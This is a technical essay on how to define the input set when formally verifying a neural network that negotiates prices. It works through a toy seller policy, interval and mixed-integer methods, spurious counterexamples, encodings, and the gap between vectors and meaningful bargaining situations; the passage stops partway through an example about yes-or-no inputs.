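# Defining "all bargaining situations" as an input set for neural network verification

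## What is being proved when a negotiating network is verified?

Neural network verification uses programs to prove statements about what a trained network will output. Testing checks the network on a finite sample of inputs, whereas a verification program tries to prove that every input in a set, usually an infinite one, leads to an acceptable output. Most of the work so far concerns image classifiers and controllers for aircraft and other machines. In principle, the method also suits a network that bargains, such as one that negotiates prices for a firm, because the firm's most basic requirement is easy to state: the network must not offer or accept terms worse than a fixed limit in any bargaining situation.

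A computer can check the part about the limit, but it cannot check "in no bargaining situation" until someone replaces those words with a set of numerical inputs. The proof then covers only that set.

### A seller with a floor

A policy is the function that maps what a negotiator observes to its next offer or acceptance, and here that function is a neural network. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports how one such network, trained by trial and error, behaved against test opponents. It exploited opponents whose concessions depended only on time, quickly reached mutually good deals with opponents that reciprocated, and tended to accept a little too early. These results are useful, but they cover only the games played and do not rule out some odd sequence of offers to which the network would respond by giving the goods away.

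The policy must respect the reservation value, which is the worst terms a negotiator will agree to. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, treat it as the value an agent receives if the talks fail, and note that other researchers use it as a minimum acceptance threshold. The two definitions are consistent because a deal worth less than the fallback is worse than no deal. A fallback also changes how one should bargain. In their example, Bo has time to make one dinner proposal to a friend. With no backup plan, the best proposal is fast food (expected utility 0.27), because the friend will very probably agree. If Bo can fall back on a freezer meal worth 0.2, the best proposal becomes sushi (0.34), which Bo likes far more but the friend will probably refuse. A proof about the reservation value doesn't address which proposal is best, only whether the policy can ever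 violate this limit.

Experiments often state a negotiator's limit in money. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024), the seller cannot go below $12,500 and the buyer cannot go above $13,500, which leaves $1,000 to divide. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating language models, the prompt instructs the buyer never to accept a price above its reservation price, but the model may fail to follow that instruction.

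A made-up seller, simple enough to check by hand, will serve as the example from here on. Prices run from 0, the lowest anyone would name, to 1, the highest, and the seller's reservation value is r = 0.4. The policy receives three numbers, all between 0 and 1: the share of the deadline that has elapsed (t), the buyer's previous offer (b1) and the buyer's latest offer (b2). It then asks for the price

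f(t, b1, b2) = 0.9 − 0.4t − 0.3 max(0, b1 − b2).

The ask starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.4 as the deadline approaches. The last term lowers it further if the buyer has just reduced its offer, as a nervous seller might. The seller accepts whenever the buyer's latest offer is at least as high as the ask it was about to make, so a lower bound on f is also a lower bound on the offers it accepts. The formula is already a very small neural network, because max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard building block of practical networks.

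| Moment in the negotiation | t | b1 | b2 | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, buyer edging up | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Halfway, buyer still rising | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Halfway, buyer backs off | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Deadline, buyer standing firm | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

All four asks are above 0.4. The property to prove is that f(x) ≥ 0.4 for every x = (t, b1, b2) in X, not just for these four rows. Everything in that statement is specified except the input set, X.

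### The query and its three answers

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the general query as an implication: if x belongs to X, then f(x) belongs to Y. For the seller, Y is every price from 0.4 upwards. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the two halves the precondition and the postcondition, older terms from software proofs. One of his examples is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The precondition covers encounters in which the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while one's own is flying fast. The postcondition caps the network's score for doing nothing, where a lower score favours an action. Somebody who knew about aircraft had to choose those numbers, and even an expert might miss corner cases. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think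 specifying the property is harder than verifying it.

Most verifiers take X in a simple geometric form, such as a box or a polytope. A box gives each input number its own lower and upper bound. The largest box for the seller is 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b2 ≤ 1. A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, written Cx ≤ d, with one inequality per row of C. Every box is a polytope, but a polytope can also relate one input to another. For example, adding the row (0, 1, −1) with a right-hand side of 0 gives b1 − b2 ≤ 0, which limits X to cases where the buyer's latest offer is no lower than its previous one. A box can't express this constraint because the range of each input is independent of the others.

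Given a network, an X and a Y, a verifier returns one of three answers:

- *Proved*: the ask is at least 0.4 at every point of X, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever try.
- *Counterexample*: a specific point of X at which the ask falls below 0.4. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on that point.
- *Unknown*: the program ran out of time, or its method was too coarse to decide. The property may still be true or false.

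A sound verifier reports "proved" only when the property holds. A complete one also never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but many give up completeness for speed.

Verifiers return "unknown" less often than they used to, at least on the problems that researchers set each other. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track, found counterexamples to 1,182 and left about 200 unsettled. Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one, yet the organisers still counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the tool in fourth place. Calling a property "proved" therefore assumes that the verifier has no bugs. The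 proof also usually applies to exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers.

### How a program covers infinitely many inputs

The simplest technique replaces each number in the network's calculation with an interval. Suppose the buyer's offers are fixed at 0.30 and then 0.45, while t can be anywhere in [0, 1]. The last term of the formula is zero because the buyer has raised its offer. The term 0.4t lies in [0, 0.4], so the ask lies in [0.5, 0.9]. The lower bound of 0.5 proves the property for every value of t in a single pass through the arithmetic.

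Trained networks are seldom this simple. Suppose training produced two internal units that both carry t, and the network computes 0.9 + 0.3t − 0.7t, which equals 0.9 − 0.4t. The interval method treats the two occurrences of t as unrelated. It adds the smallest possible 0.3t, which is 0, and subtracts the largest possible 0.7t, which is 0.7, to get a lower bound of 0.2. The ask could reach 0.2 only if t were 0 and 1 at once, so the proof fails even though the ask never drops below 0.5. In a simpler example from Albarghouthi, x + (−x) is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval method can show only that the sum lies between −1 and 1.

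Splitting the range of t into smaller pieces fixes this but takes more computation. On [0, 0.5], the lower bound is 0.9 + 0 − 0.35 = 0.55, which is high enough. On [0.5, 1], it is 0.9 + 0.15 − 0.7 = 0.35, which is too low, so we split that half again. The two quarters give bounds of 0.525 and 0.425, which are both high enough, so the three proofs together cover the whole range. This procedure is called branch and bound, and the best tools at the 2026 competition combine it with sharper bounds than plain intervals. Another approach encodes the network exactly as a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. A solver then searches for the lowest possible output, and the answer is exact if the solver finishes. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and on large networks the solver can exceed any time limit.

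### False alarms and spurious violations

The bound of 0.2 in the last example is a false alarm, because no value of t makes the seller ask 0.2 given those offers from the buyer. The figure comes from loose bounds, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a tool that relies on such bounds can report a violation of a property that holds. A more precise verifier eliminates the false alarm. The competition guards against this mistake by accepting a claimed violation only if the tool supplies the offending input, which the organisers then run through the network.

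With the input t = 1, b1 = 1, b2 = 0, the buyer has offered the top price and then, at the deadline, offered 0. The policy's asking price is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.2. This is the same number as before, but this time the network really does output it, and running the network again will confirm this. But if the marketplace rejects any offer lower than the buyer's previous one, this input describes a negotiation that could not take place there. The set M of meaningful inputs contains those that encode a bargaining situation that could occur. A true counterexample whose input lies outside M is a spurious violation.

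A better verifier will probably just find a spurious violation sooner. One can remove the violation by retraining the network or by changing X, but changing X means deciding what counts as bargaining. Albarghouthi encounters the same problem with images. He writes that requiring two image classifiers to agree on every possible input is hopeless because most combinations of pixels are "meaningless noise", and he proposes requiring agreement only on images close to those in a chosen collection.

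### How much of the guarantee comes from X

A proof over a set covers every subset of it but nothing outside it. If X contains only the second row of the table, the property is true, the proof takes one line, and the seller's owner has learned nothing new. For the same network, the property is false when X is the largest box, because it fails at the input (1, 1, 0). Anyone who wants a certificate can therefore get one by shrinking X until the proof succeeds, but this leaves some meaningful inputs unchecked.

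Even a very small change to the input set can affect whether a property holds. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a property that was true on the original set could become false on the slightly larger one, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the constraints exactly.

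Researchers also differ in how much they include in X. Most of the competition's problems concern small neighbourhoods around known data points, or part of the range a system can visit. The cersyve control problems have two to six input numbers, and their proposers stress that they cover the entire bounded state space. The made-up seller has about as many inputs, and covering the whole state space is close in ambition to covering "every bargaining situation".

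Nobody appears to have published a verification of a negotiating network over a formally defined domain of bargaining situations. The competition's problems include collision avoidance, power grids, malware detection and filters for chatbot questions, but no negotiator. In recent work, verifiable negotiation can mean something else. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), a software layer runs checks while the agents negotiate, and its clearest measured benefit was less variable results. The evidence on how to choose X therefore comes from image classifiers, controllers and text classifiers, and any conclusion about bargaining is an inference from that evidence.

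Auctions are the closest economic parallel. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) studied how much a bidder could gain by lying to a network that takes in bids and decides who gets which items and who pays what. Their certifier fixes how much each bidder truly values the items and then searches all the bids that one of them could make. In one setup with two bidders and two items, an ordinary search for profitable lies found an average gain of 0.008, while the certified figure was 0.013, so the ordinary search seems to have missed a good part of the possible gain. Each certificate holds for only one set of valuations, so the certifier has to run again if those valuations change.

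In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) prove that when their network awards a single item, a winner who raises her bid while the others keep theirs still wins. They use mixed-integer programming to check this property exactly for every combination of bids between 0 and 1, which forces them to use tiny networks. When a check fails, the bids that violate the property can be added to the training data as cases to correct.

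The auction model's X is a plain box, and the model assumes that every combination of bids in it has some chance of occurring, so X and M coincide. The seller's network has three inputs, two of which are successive moves by the same buyer and the third the clock. The rules of the negotiation can therefore exclude some combinations of these inputs that a box would include.

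## What is a bargaining situation, and what does the network receive instead?

Determining which combinations of the seller's inputs the rules exclude requires a definition of what a negotiation consists of. Economists and computer scientists have written several definitions for different purposes, and "every bargaining situation" means something different under each.

### Two utilities and a fallback

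Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He gives each person a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much that person wants it, and plots every agreement open to them as a point whose coordinates are the two utilities. The bargaining situation is the set of these points, together with the point where they don't cooperate, which he places at (0, 0). He assumes the set is bounded and includes its edges. He also assumes it is convex, because the two can toss a coin to choose between two agreements. A few conditions on what counts as a fair bargain single out the point where the product of the two gains is largest.

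In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap goods without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each of the nine goods can go to either of them, so there are 512 possible allocations, not counting random mixtures of them. In the solution, Bill trades away everything but the box, and Jack everything but the hat. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The graph doesn't record any of the goods. Nash treats it as a complete representation of the situation's essential features, so a swap of different goods with the same utilities would be the same situation.

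If the made-up seller faces a buyer who will pay at most 0.6, and utility is measured in money, a price p gains the seller p − 0.4 and the buyer 0.6 − p. Nash's solution is to split the difference at 0.5. This description is the same in every round, whatever the buyer has offered. The policy, however, receives the clock and two offers, with no direct information about the buyer's limit. Nash's situation and the policy's input therefore don't determine each other, and a proof about the policy needs a definition that includes offers.

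### Histories and private information

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing a division until one accepts the other's proposal. The situation a player faces is the history, which is the list of all offers so far. Delay makes an agreement worth less to the players, but there is no deadline, so a history can be any length.

Nash also assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. Harsanyi and Selten dropped this assumption in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, which models bargaining without this knowledge as a formal game and selects among its equilibrium points. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, instead generalises Nash's solution from a set of axioms. A player's "type" is whatever that player knows and the other doesn't, such as the buyer's limit.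 A full description of the situation then includes both players' types and their beliefs about each other.

A theory that predicts the outcome needs probabilities for these types, but a proof about the reservation value doesn't. The ask depends only on the policy's input, so two buyers with different limits who have made the same offers at the same time get the same ask. Types matter only for deciding which offers could occur. If every buyer were "highly rational", as Nash assumes, no buyer would offer more than the good was worth to them, so fewer inputs would be possible. That assumption is reasonable for a theory of fair bargains but risky for a guarantee, because a confused or malicious buyer can still enter a higher offer. From here on, a situation "could occur" if the rules of the negotiation permit it, however foolish the players' moves.

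### What negotiation software assumes

Researchers who build negotiating agents use a more concrete definition. Florijn and colleagues describe a typical setting, which has a finite list of possible agreements, a utility between 0 and 1 for each agreement, Rubinstein's alternating offers, a maximum number of rounds and a private reservation value. The agent doesn't know its opponent's utilities.

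With n possible agreements and k rounds, one side has n^k possible sequences of bids, a finite number that grows quickly. Five issues with ten options each make 100,000 agreements, so ten rounds allow 10^50 sequences. Florijn and colleagues find the best sequence in a number of steps that grows only as n²k. However, they assume that the opponent's probability of accepting each bid stays constant, so their result can't support a guarantee against every opponent.

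Bargaining settings can also be written in the Game Description Language (GDL), which expresses a game's rules in logic so that a program can play a game it has never seen from the rules alone. De Jonge and Zhang, in *GDL as a unifying domain description language for declarative automated negotiation*, aim for a single algorithm that can negotiate in many domains. They show that GDL can describe Genius and Colored Trails, two common test-beds for negotiating agents. They also prove that the possible agreements in any Genius domain correspond to a set of strategies in a game that GDL can describe efficiently. For verification, this means that "every Genius domain" can be an exact, machine-readable class. But GDL describes the rules of the negotiation and does not specify which numbers a particular neural network will receive.

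### What "all" ranges over

Put together, these definitions give the word "all" several things to range over, and the example seller receives only a small part of them.

| What can vary | What limits it | What the seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| The issues (price, delivery date, warranty) | Nothing, unless the owner fixes them | Price only |
| The values of each issue | The marketplace's price range and smallest step | Numbers from 0 to 1 |
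| The opponents, with their limits, beliefs and habits | Nothing | The last two offers |
| The length of the history | The deadline, if there is one | The share of the deadline elapsed |
| The seller's own reservation value | The owner's instructions | Nothing, because it is always 0.4 |

The seller's network always takes three numbers, but a bargaining situation has no limit on the number of issues or the variety of opponents, or on the length of its history if there is no deadline. Nash's sets are no easier to fit into a fixed number of inputs, because a convex set can have any number of corners.

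A designer can cap what varies, for instance by fixing the issues and the number of rounds, or summarise it, as the seller does by keeping only the last two offers. Another option is a recurrent network, which reads a history one offer at a time and keeps an internal memory. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey of properties one might want to verify, Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out that such a network is essentially a state machine. Its properties are statements about sequences of inputs, which engineers already express in temporal logic. A recurrent network keeps the whole history, but the proof then has to cover every sequence rather than every vector.

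A proof that the ask never falls below 0.4 does not show that the ask is high enough for a good whose owner needs at least 0.6. A policy for many goods would take the reservation value r as a fourth input, and the property would become f(t, b1, b2, r) ≥ r. The example seller would violate this property when r is above 0.5, because it asks 0.5 at the deadline for every good.

### The encoding, and the inputs that mean something

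Let the seller work on a marketplace with these rules. Prices run from $0 to $100 in whole cents, there are 20 rounds, the buyer makes one offer per round, and the site rejects any offer lower than the buyer's previous one. The seller's floor is $40. The encoding e is the function that turns a situation on this site into the network's input:

e(situation) = (round / 20, previous offer / $100, latest offer / $100).

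In round 10, the situation of a buyer who has raised their offer from $30 to $45 is encoded as (0.5, 0.30, 0.45). Round 1 has no previous offer, so the programmer has to choose a value for it. Here, e repeats the latest offer.

The set M of meaningful inputs is the image of e, meaning all the vectors that e produces from situations the rules permit. In each round after the first, there are 50,015,001 pairs of whole-cent offers in which the second is at least as high as the first. Over 20 rounds, M comes to about 950 million points. These points form a grid, with neighbouring prices 0.0001 apart and neighbouring rounds 0.05 apart, and fill none of the volume of the box from 0 to 1. The input (0.5, 0.30005, 0.45) lies between grid points because it would require an offer of $30.005, which no buyer on the site can make.

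*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a yes-or-no input that a programmer codes as 1.0 or 0.0. A specification can restrict the input to exactly 0 or exactly 1, but each such choice makes the proof take much more computation. The usual practice is to specify only that the input lies between 0 and 1, which allows values such as 0.005 and 0.97 that have no meaning. A negotiation over ten optional extras would have 1,024 combinations of yes and no, and the seller's two prices have far more possible combinations.

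An encoding can also map several situations to the same input. A buyer who offered $10, $30 and $45 in rounds 8 to 10 produces the same vector as one who offered $29, $30 and $45. This is harmless here because the floor is $40 in both cases, so one proof covers both. But suppose the owner used the same network to sell a chair with a floor of $40 and a table with a floor of $60. At the deadline, with the buyer standing firm, the network would output a price of $50 for either item, which is above the chair's floor but $10 below the table's. A verifier that receives only vectors cannot detect this mistake, so the encoding has to preserve everything the property depends on.

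### When nobody can write the encoding

The marketplace can compute e because it already stores the round and the offers as numbers. Suppose instead that the buyer writes, "I could maybe stretch to forty-five if you throw in delivery." The system receives a string, but no program produced that string from a record of the round and the offer. Another buyer in the same position would have written something else. Converting the sentence into a vector with a language model doesn't supply the missing function, because the model's input is the sentence, not the situation.

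Camera images raise the same difficulty. Seshia and colleagues propose a "semantic feature space" for them, whose points list the cars, pedestrians and road conditions in a scene. Turning such a point into an image, which they call rendering, corresponds to e. They acknowledge that work on defining such spaces was only beginning, and that rendering may need further parameters. For a buyer's message, those parameters would have to cover wording, spelling, language, tone and whatever else the buyer chose to mention, and it is hard to see how anyone would write down their full range.

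Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification of a human perception task that a network takes over. They are more optimistic about specifying the whole system. For an automatic braking system, one can state exactly that the car must keep a minimum distance from obstacles while it is moving, even if nobody can define which images contain an obstacle. The same should hold for a negotiator that reads messages, since "never sign a contract below $40" is precise. It is harder to work back from that requirement to a set of inputs for the network. In earlier work, Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system-level requirement, but they describe those constraints as guidance on where to search for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

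Cordeiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about what they call the data manifold, the inputs that a network will encounter in operation. They argue that specifications should cover only those inputs, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of them.

### Three separate proofs

Where e exists, the guarantee in dollars still has to be connected to the verifier's result about vectors. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) present in *Vehicle* a way to organise this work and a tool that does part of it. They write the decision-making part of a system as u ∘ f ∘ e, read from right to left. The encoding e turns a meaningful object into a vector, the network f turns that vector into another, and a function u turns the result back into something meaningful. An ordinary program s then uses the answer. For the seller, u multiplies the ask by $100 and rounds it to the nearest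 cent, and s is the software that posts the ask, accepts high enough offers and stops at the deadline.

The guarantee for the whole system follows from three smaller proofs:

- *The program*: ∀h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)). If the pricing function h never asks less than $40 in a permitted situation (Φ), then the software never sells for less than $40 (Ψ). This proof doesn't mention the neural network.
- *The link*: ∀g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e). If any network g has the property about vectors (Ξ), then the same network with e before it and u after it has the property in dollars.
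- *The network*: Ξ(f). This particular network has the property about vectors, which here means that f(x) ≥ 0.4 for every x in X.

A neural network verifier deals only with the last of these. The link holds if X contains e(s) for every permitted situation s and u never turns an acceptable ask into an unacceptable one. The second condition can also fail. If the floor were $40.50 and u rounded down to whole dollars, an ask of 0.407 would satisfy the network property, but the site would post it as $40, which is below the floor.

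Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for proving the link. Neural network verifiers aren't designed to reason about discrete objects or about arbitrary code in e and u. Proof assistants, which check a proof as a person builds it step by step, can handle such code, but the person would have to write the property of the vectors by hand, possibly for tens of thousands of inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term for the mismatch itself, such as the yes-or-no input that can equal 0.97. In both uses, the statements people care about concern meaningful objects, while the verifier checks statements about vectors.

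The Vehicle tool lets the user write the property in ordinary units, together with e and u, and compiles it into queries for a verifier. Its main example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a shifting cross-wind. The controller receives the current and previous readings of the car's position, much as the seller receives the buyer's last two offers. The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres, so while the car is on the road, a reading can be at most 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 metres from the centre. The input set is therefore all pairs of readings between −3.25 and 3.25. For every such pair, the controller's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. A separate proof in Agda, a proof assistant, shows that a controller with this property keeps the car on the road, provided the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time.

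The encoding adds 4 to each reading and divides by 8. In the compiled queries that Daggitt and colleagues print, the limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and one side of the safety condition becomes 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. The verifier searches for values that satisfy this inequality because they would break the property. Few people could tell from the inequality whether someone had specified the right property. If the verifier finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into the original units. For a seller, it might report "round 20, previous offer $100, latest offer $0", which anyone who knows the marketplace would recognise as impossible.

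The input set in the car example is well founded because its limit of 3.25 follows from the width of the road and the accuracy of the sensor, not from data. The proof about the program shows that this limit is enough. A marketplace's written rules could supply limits for a negotiator in the same way, though nobody seems to have tried this.

Vehicle can close the gap only if the user can write e down. It also accepts only linear constraints, because the verifier it relies on accepts nothing else, and natural conditions are often not linear. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a car that must start braking while its distance from the car in front is still greater than v²/2B, where v is the closing speed and B the braking force. The v² term makes this condition nonlinear. In bargaining, a budget on unit price times quantity would raise the same problem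 if the network received both as inputs. Daggitt and colleagues also call their own car example a toy scenario, and say that the approach isn't easy to apply to language or vision, where clear criteria of correctness are lacking.

### Three sets and two kinds of error

Whoever commissions the proof chooses X, whereas the rules and the encoding determine M. A third set, D, contains the deliverable inputs, the ones somebody could cause the deployed network to receive, whether or not they mean anything. If the marketplace checks every offer before passing it on, D is no larger than M, but if a buyer's software can send numbers straight to the network, D may be the whole box. A buyer who gains from the seller's mistakes has a motive to produce inputs that never arise in normal operation, although Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour on them. D therefore also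 matters to what a seller can credibly promise.

The verifier may find spurious violations where X extends beyond M, and the proof leaves some situations unchecked if X omits part of M.

A proof over an X that contains all of M is valid for M, because a proof over a set covers all its subsets. The extra inputs can make the proof harder or make it fail, but they can't make a successful proof wrong. X therefore doesn't have to match the thin grid exactly. For example, a proof over every amount from $30.00 to $30.01 covers both of those offers, even though it also covers amounts between them, such as $30.005, that aren't on the grid.

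The same set can be large enough for one marketplace and too small for another. Adding b1 ≤ b2 to the box gives a polytope in which the buyer never lowers its offer, so the seller's ask is always at least 0.5 and the property holds. A second site has the same rules, except that buyers may lower their offers. In round 19 a buyer offers $50, which the seller turns down because it is about to ask $52. In round 20 the buyer drops to $10. The input is now (1, 0.50, 0.10), which is outside the polytope, and the seller asks $38, which is $2 below its floor.

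| Input set X | Site that forbids lower offers | Site that allows lower offers |
|---|---|---|
| The whole box | Contains M, but the property fails, and every violation is spurious | Contains M, and the property fails in negotiations that can happen |
| The box with b1 ≤ b2 | Contains M, and the proof covers every permitted situation | The proof succeeds but leaves out part of M, including the $38 ask |

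In the bottom row, the verifier receives the same query for both sites and returns "proved" each time. Only the site's rules show whether that result is a guarantee.

The earlier counterexample (1, 1, 0) is more awkward on the second site. The rules allow a buyer to offer $100 and then $0, but this seller would have accepted the $100 and ended the negotiation. Excluding such inputs from M because this seller never reaches them would make M depend on the policy, and the owner would have to work out M again after every round of training. It is simpler to define M by the rules alone and accept that the current seller will never reach some of the violations in M.

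A superset of M is good enough, so the practical task is to show that X contains M. On the first marketplace, the proof takes a few lines because the rule against lower offers implies b1 ≤ b2 and the price range implies the bounds of the box. A negotiator that reads messages has no list of rules from which to derive such a set, so there is no way yet to prove that any X smaller than the set of all possible messages contains every message that could matter.

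## Why do boxes and polytopes admit situations that cannot occur?

Any X that contains all of M will do, and for the example seller, the simplest set certain to contain it is the whole box. A box can't relate one input to another, as the rules of a negotiation often do, so it also includes combinations of inputs that break those rules, and the verifier has to check them too.

### The violations in one corner

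In the box, the seller asks less than 0.4 whenever 0.4t + 0.3(b1 − b2) is greater than 0.5. Even at the deadline, this happens only if the buyer has cut its offer by more than a third of the price range. If the buyer cuts its offer from 1 to 0, more than half of the time must have passed. The inputs with an ask below 0.4 form a pyramid at the corner (1, 1, 0), where the ask has its minimum of 0.2. The pyramid's edges along the three axes are 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3 long, so its volume is 1/6 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/27, or just under 4% of the box.

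On a marketplace that rejects lower offers, half of the box describes things no buyer can do. The whole pyramid lies in that half, so every violation in it is spurious. Testing the network on random points of the box would produce a violation about once in 27 tries, but testing it on real negotiations from the site would never produce one.

A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each of them, and a linear function on a box or polytope is lowest at a corner. A search for the worst case therefore tends to end at inputs with several numbers at their limits at once, such as a top offer followed by a zero offer at the deadline. The rules often exclude such combinations.

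The share of the box that breaks the rule grows quickly with the length of the history. Suppose a policy received all 20 of the buyer's offers instead of the last two. Only one ordering of 20 different prices, the rising one, satisfies the rule, so the permitted histories fill 1/20! of the box, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

### A rule helps only if the verifier uses it

On a site that rejects lower offers, adding the constraint b1 ≤ b2 is enough to keep the ask at 0.5 or more, but whether a verifier can prove this depends on how it computes its bounds.

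The interval method uses only the fact that b1 and b2 each lie between 0 and 1. It therefore gives the same bounds for the polytope as for the whole box, with b1 − b2 as high as 1 and the ask as low as 0.2. The network does output 0.2 at a point in the box, but not at any point with b1 ≤ b2, so 0.2 is a false alarm for the polytope.

A mixed-integer program avoids this difficulty because the inequality becomes one more constraint, and the solver finds that b1 − b2 can't exceed 0. A bounding method can get the same result by keeping b1 − b2 as an expression and computing its maximum over the polytope only at the end.

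Changing the input variables also works. The buyer's two offers can be replaced by its previous offer b1 and its raise g, so that b2 = b1 + g. The last term of the formula then becomes 0.3 max(0, −g), which is zero for every g from 0 to 1, so plain intervals are enough to prove a bound of 0.5. The new box still contains impossible situations, such as a previous offer of 0.8 followed by a raise of 0.8, but they don't prevent the proof because the ask stays above the floor there too.

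If the tool can handle only intervals, we can cover the polytope with smaller boxes. Cutting the range of each offer into thirds makes nine squares. Three of them contain only falling offers, apart from corner points shared with other squares, so we can drop them. In the remaining six, b1 exceeds b2 by at most 1/3, and the interval bound is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is just enough. Cutting the ranges into quarters instead leaves ten squares, and the bound then has a little room to spare.

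| Input set | Method | Lower bound on the ask |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | Intervals | 0.2, which the network really outputs |
| b1 ≤ b2 | Intervals | 0.2, a false alarm |
| Six boxes covering b1 ≤ b2 | Intervals | 0.4 |
| Ten boxes covering b1 ≤ b2 | Intervals | 0.425 |
| b1 ≤ b2 | Mixed-integer program | 0.5, the true minimum |

The small boxes still contain some falling offers, but the falls are small and this seller reacts mildly to them. With 20 offers instead of two, cutting each range into thirds would give 3²⁰ boxes, about 3.5 billion before dropping any, so a method that uses the inequalities directly has a large advantage.

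### Counterexamples that look like noise

The same effect occurs with images, which have many more inputs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) checked small networks that classify handwritten digits, using images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, or 196 inputs. They checked whether a network's confidence always exceeds a given threshold when it assigns an image to a certain digit.

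With no restriction on the inputs, the verifier had to consider every possible combination of pixel values, and the counterexamples were "often random noise". Xie and his co-authors found none that looked close to the original data. They judged this by eye and printed a selection, but did not say how many counterexamples they had examined, so the comparison illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

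They then restricted the check to images resembling the training data, using a second network to decide which images those were. They consider the two counterexamples they print from this run far more meaningful than the earlier, noisy ones. The property still failed for every digit classifier they tested. This is unsurprising, since they had done nothing in training to make it hold, but it means that the noisy counterexamples were not evidence that the networks behaved well on digits.

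The same caution applies to the seller, because a verifier usually stops at the first counterexample. If that is (1, 1, 0), the owner learns nothing about the permitted half of the box. Only the separate proof on the polytope shows that the permitted half is safe. Xie and colleagues had no such polytope, because nobody can write down inequalities that separate digits from noise.

### Where a box is the right shape

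A box is a suitable input set when each input can take any value in its range regardless of the others. This is true of the aircraft network in Albarghouthi's example, which belongs to ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks that researchers have long used to test verifiers. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. Another aircraft can be at almost any distance in any direction, and its position does little to limit its speed. Nearly every point in the box describes an encounter that could happen, so a violation anywhere in it deserves attention.

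Similarly, in the sealed-bid auctions that Curry and colleagues certify, each bid can be anything between 0 and 1, and one bidder's offer for an item doesn't limit anyone's offer for another item.

The certifier's search of the whole range also matters. Curry and colleagues plot the most profitable lie next to the truthful bid for an auction with one bidder and two items. The two are often far apart, even though the largest gain in the plot is only 0.014. A search limited to bids near the truthful one would have missed many of these lies.

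The time it takes to search a box depends on its number of dimensions. Only one bidder's bids vary in each certificate, so an extra item adds a dimension but an extra bidder does not. A certificate took 5 seconds on average with three bidders and two items, and 161 seconds with two bidders and three items.

Whether a box is enough depends on what the network receives as well as on the subject. If bidders could raise their bids over several rounds and the network received the successive bids, the auction would also need order constraints. Conversely, a seller whose network received only the clock and the latest offer would need only a box, even on the site that rejects lower offers, because the latest offer there can still take any value in any round. Such a seller couldn't react to a buyer's concessions, though, because it couldn't tell how much the buyer had raised the offer.

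### Rules that no single polytope can express

An order rule is easy to add because one linear inequality expresses it. Other common rules don't fit into any single polytope.

Suppose a site lets buyers either repeat their previous offer or raise it by at least $5. A buyer may offer $30 and then $30 again, or $30 and then $35, but not $30 and then $32. A polytope that contains two points also contains the straight line between them, so any polytope containing both permitted pairs also contains the forbidden one. The exact rule needs an "or": b2 = b1, or b2 ≥ b1 + 0.05. Each half is a polytope, and the verifier can check them in turn.

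Yes-or-no choices cause the same problem. Suppose a seller's network also receives a number d, which is 1 if the price includes delivery and 0 if it doesn't, and at the deadline it asks for

0.5 − 0.4 min(d, 1 − d).

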